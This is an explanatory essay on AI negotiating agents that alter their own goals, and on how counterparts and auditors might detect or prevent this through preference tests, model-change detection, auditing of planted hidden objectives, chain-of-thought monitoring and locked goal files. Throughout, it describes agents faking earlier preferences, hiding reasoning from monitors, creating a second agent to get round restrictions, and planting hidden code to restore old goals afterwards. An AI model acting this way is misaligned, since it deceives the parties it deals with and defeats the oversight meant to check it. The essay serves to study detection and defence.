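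A matching hash shows B only that the file is the same. B should also ask for hashes of A's memory and weights, and check how A behaves. Tallam recommends comparing an agent with a baseline profile over time instead of reviewing each edit separately, because small changes can add up. If A raised its minimum by $1 a day, no single edit would look serious, but after 30 days it would be asking for $80.

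### Testing choices before and after

B can find the lowest offer A will accept by asking whether A would take $50 over nothing, then halving the remaining range with each further question. Seven questions are enough to find it to the nearest dollar. If B asks again a month later and gets a much higher figure, A has either changed or started to bluff.

A broader test would look for changes that B hadn't thought to ask about. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses 12,500 comparisons between pairs drawn from 500 items, a method it adapts from Mazeika and colleagues. It assumes that a model's utility for each item varies randomly around an average, with a standard deviation of 1. If two items $x$ and $y$ have averages $m_x$ and $m_y$, the model picks $x$ with probability

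$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If $m_x$ is one unit higher than $m_y$, the model still chooses $y$ about 24 percent of the time, so B can infer very little from one changed answer.

Answers can also change for trivial reasons, such as the order of the options. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested whether models chose the same option when the order of two options was reversed. In one part of the test, the models chose the same option for 92 to 98 percent of prompt pairs. If B used one order in the first test and the other order in the second, up to 8 percent of an unaltered agent's answers might change. B can avoid this by using both orders each time.

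It is less clear whether such tests predict what an agent will do in a negotiation. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these correctly predicted 94 percent of the models' other choices. But the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behavior. *Mind the Gap* (2026) distinguishes the values a model ranks highest when asked directly from those it favors when choosing an action in a dilemma. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) had models answer with a single token, which reveals their preferences before they reason. It leaves open whether those preferences would change if the models reasoned first, as a negotiating agent usually would.

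A could also prepare for the tests. If it expects to alter itself in March, it can falsely claim in January that it would never accept less than $80. When B compares that claim with A's true answer after the alteration, it would find no change. Real deals are better evidence than A's answers. If A accepted $50 in January, it was willing to do so then, and it could have hidden this only by turning the money down.

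### Inspecting the model

Several methods test directly whether a model has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats the problem as a two-stage statistical test. An outsider first collects responses from the model, then later checks whether new responses could have come from the same weights. The outsider tries to avoid false alarms and missed changes while asking as few questions as possible.

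Such tests can be very sensitive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning from the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. However, only 23 percent of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, provided those probabilities. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests whether providers secretly replace one model with another. It stayed within its false-alarm limit on all 26 ordinary honest services and could detect 10 percent substitution with a few hundred requests, costing cents.

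To run the tests, B would need access to the model from before the change, and a positive result wouldn't show what had changed. B could get the same result whether the developer had fixed a bug in A's arithmetic or made A more demanding. The tests could also miss a change to A's goal file, because editing that file doesn't alter the weights.

Researchers can look for particular goals inside a model instead. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) compares a model's internal activity with that of a panel of other models and examines the activity that the comparison can't explain. The researchers planted three hidden objectives in each of two models, such as promoting a fictional dessert. The unexplained activity included features that were 5 to 22 times as active when a model was pursuing its objective as on ordinary prompts. Suppressing these features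 stopped the behavior. However, the researchers knew which prompts would bring out each objective. The method also finds what is unusual in a model compared with others, whether or not it is new, so C's need for $80 might stand out as clearly as A's.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that its method worked on all seven models tested from AuditBench, a collection of models with planted behaviors. It first screened 13 models and kept only those that showed their hidden behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than an ordinary model did. A subtler alteration might be harder to uncover.

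*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) measured how often an AI auditor with various tools recognized models fine-tuned for harmful purposes. Its figures are the most useful to compare with the 37.5 percent threshold. The table also shows what A could expect from demanding $80 if B recognized A's alterations equally often.

| Auditor's tools | Recognized, with 1% false alarms | A's average | Recognized, with 5% false alarms | A's average |
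|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning the models | 1.4% | $78.88 | 6.9% | $74.48 |
| Viewing the training data | 23.1% | $61.52 | 43.1% | $45.52 |
| All tools | 56.2% | $35.04 | 60.1% | $31.92 |

If B could only ask questions, it would hardly reduce A's gain. With access to the training data, B could deter a demand for $80 if it accepted a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, but A could still profit by demanding $99. With all the tools, B could deter every demand. But more tools didn't always help. An auditor that had every tool in the final setup except the ability to run code recognized only 4.2 percent at the stricter setting. The auditors also had trouble clearing models with harmless fine-tuning. A change in what an agent will accept may be harder to detect than training for harmful purposes. A's owner would also have to show A's training data to B, the party it is bargaining against.

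Some AI judges make far more errors. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested whether language models could spot hidden intentions in text. OpenAI's o3 missed 52 percent of them, while Claude Opus 4 wrongly flagged 66 percent of harmless cases. If B relied on a judge like o3, B would still deter A from demanding $80. With a judge like Claude Opus 4, B could lose about two-thirds of its deals with agents like C.

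### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text, called a chain of thought, might reveal why an agent changed its goals. If A wrote "B will offer more if I can't accept less than $80" and then edited its file, B would have excellent evidence of A's motive. But someone has to read the reasoning from when the edit was made, because by the time A meets B, it really prefers getting nothing to getting $50 and can honestly say so. If A's owner made the edit, A may never have reasoned about it.

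Models also omit influences from their written reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions, as Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) recounts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. If agents disclosed their reasons for altering themselves at these rates, 25 percent would be too low to deter A and 39 percent would barely be enough. Other researchers have since argued that a hint can shape the written steps without being named, so these figures may understate how faithful the reasoning was.

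Monitoring a model's chain of thought has become less reliable in newer models. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated this lack of control as reassuring. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast puts the increase in OpenAI's measure of control at 16.1 to 60.9 percent. Astra's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decline in how well monitors can use the reasoning "substantial". OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding coded messages in ordinary text, but concluded that auditors need methods that don't depend on reading the chain of thought.

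Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect the trend to continue. They found that better base models and some changes in architecture can let a model solve more problems without writing down its reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor.

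Astra uses a looped design, which runs its internal calculations repeatedly before producing text. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about its effect on Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. In December, its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also concluded that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor were weakening.

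More text doesn't always help the monitor. Exame describes an AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19 percent of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51 percent when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records. In other tests, the reasoning helped monitors find problems. Still, it might help B to examine what A did to its files before reading A's explanation.

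*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for this kind of monitoring to work. For example, a model must need written reasoning to solve complex problems, and the monitor must recognize harm when it appears. If the conditions failed independently, each would have to hold about 82 percent of the time for B to reach the 37.5 percent threshold.

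When a model's reasoning has become less useful to monitors, training may be able to restore some of that usefulness. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its output. They tried it on three test models with this problem, and all three improved. Because the method doesn't use a monitor during training, it avoids teaching the model to fool one.

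### Keeping goals out of the agent's reach

If A can't edit its goals, B has less to detect. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes software for running agents that separates what an agent can do from what it is allowed to do. The software keeps an agent's permissions and budget in a store that the agent can't write to, and only the software can add to the log of the agent's sessions. An agent can give permissions to agents it creates, but never to itself.

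L3M is less strict about goals. Each agent starts from a shared "persona", a set of files containing instructions, a personality and long-term memories. Only a human can publish changes to the shared version, but an agent may edit its own copy. Agent A could write an $80 minimum into its copy. However, the log records the instructions an agent starts with, so it should show when the new minimum took effect.

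L3M's rule for build scripts could close this gap. A human reads a script and approves a hash of its exact contents, and any later edit cancels the approval. If the same rule covered goal files, A could change "minimum share: 50" to 80, but the software wouldn't load the new file until a human had approved it. For reward, Eisenach and colleagues similarly recommend that someone other than the agent hold the criteria for judging it, because an agent that can edit its own test can raise its score by making the test easier.

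In *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, Yang (2026) proposes a stricter design that nobody has yet built. Each agent has a signed contract stating its goals. The permissions, evaluator and audit log belong to a separate administrative account, and for high-risk systems they may also be on a separate machine. The agent can ask for more authority but can't grant it to itself, and the system refuses the request if the audit log is incomplete. An agent can switch immediately to a mode with less authority, but it needs the owner's approval to switch to one with more.

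In bargaining, Yang's last rule would let A lower its minimum freely but not raise it. That would protect B better than it would protect A's owner, since B could still persuade A to record a lower minimum. The owner would probably want to approve changes in both directions.

These restrictions can make agents less effective or require more computation. In L3M's tests on 37 computing tasks, agents solved 42 percent when they could run general commands without review, and 27 percent when they had only tools whose effects were reversible or limited in advance. Having a second model review each command didn't significantly change the success rate, but it increased the number of model calls by about 85 percent. In 2.4 percent of reviews, the two models didn't reach agreement and a human would have needed to decide. Edits to a goal file should be much rarer than commands, so reviewing them would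 take less work.

Agents could still get around the restrictions. Eisenach and colleagues prove properties of individual checks, not the safety of a whole session, and a human can still approve a bad request. An agent with unrestricted access to its machine could rewrite its own permissions if a reviewer let the command through. A could also leave its own goals unchanged and create a second agent instructed to refuse anything under $80. The second agent would need no extra permissions for this, since anyone can refuse an offer.

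The person who approves A's changes may want A to demand more, because A's owner gets the extra $30. Write-protection can even make matters worse for B. If the owner sets the minimum to $80 and then gives up the power to edit it, neither A nor its owner can withdraw the demand. A locked goal file reassures B only if B can tell that the owner locked it before there was anything to gain from changing it.

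### Who would keep the records

When A and B have different owners, neither side is a good record keeper, because A's owner profits if a new demand looks old, while B can offer less if an old demand looks new. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes keeping evidence of agents' messages and human approvals outside the organizations involved, so that others can check the order of events and whether anybody later changed the records. A marketplace where agents negotiate could provide this service, or agents could sign each other's hashes, as those in the OpenLife experiment did.

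The record keeper doesn't need to see A's goals. A's owner could deposit a hash of the goal file every month and reveal the file only when A claims that it has always needed $80. The record keeper would then hash the file and check that the result matches the old deposit.

This works only if each agent has a single history. Otherwise, A's owner could deposit two files every month, one with a minimum of $50 and one with a minimum of $80, and later reveal whichever suited the negotiation. The record keeper would have to give each agent one identity and accept only one file per month for it. Even then, the owner could start a new agent with no history, so B might want the record to cover the owner's earlier agents too.

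Agents like C could volunteer their records, and B could treat demands without a record as new. B would then not have to investigate every agent, but a newly built agent that really needs $80 would have trouble proving that it does.

### Hidden reversion to old goals

An agent could also alter its goals for the negotiation and change them back afterwards. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI might hide a virus near its code to restore its old utility function after some time. The AI has to set this up before it alters its goals, and the virus has to work without the altered AI's consent, because the altered AI won't want to change back.

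One of the main drawbacks of a real change for A is that it must make later decisions with the wrong preferences. If those decisions would cost A $10 by its baseline preferences, the change pays only if $80(1-d) - 10 > 50$, and B can deter it by recognizing 25 percent of alterations. If A can restore its old goals as soon as it has the money, it avoids this loss, and the threshold goes back up to 37.5 percent.

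B can also benefit from suspecting a hidden reversion. If B thinks A will change back before the talks end with probability $h$, B can offer $50 and wait. B expects $50h from waiting and $20 from giving in, so it should wait if $h$ is above 0.4. A could prevent this by making the reversion depend on a signed deal instead of a date, since A would then remain altered as long as B held out.

Distrust is more harmful when one side relies on the other's new goals after the agreement. An AI that has made itself hate breaking promises is no safer to deal with if its old goal will return before it has to keep its promise. Miller and colleagues think that many AIs might try to reassure their partners by adopting utility functions that are easy to verify by reading their code. But a partner would also have to check for hidden code that could replace the function.

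Alterations can also create problems for the altered agent. In a story by Miller and colleagues, an AI suspects that its past self planted such a mechanism and gave it false memories to conceal it. The AI uses considerable computing power to search for the mechanism and briefly considers destroying itself. An agent that plans to change back can't be sure of succeeding either. If its memories preserve some of the new behavior, as they may have done in Tallam's experiment, A could restore its old goal file and still turn down the next $50.
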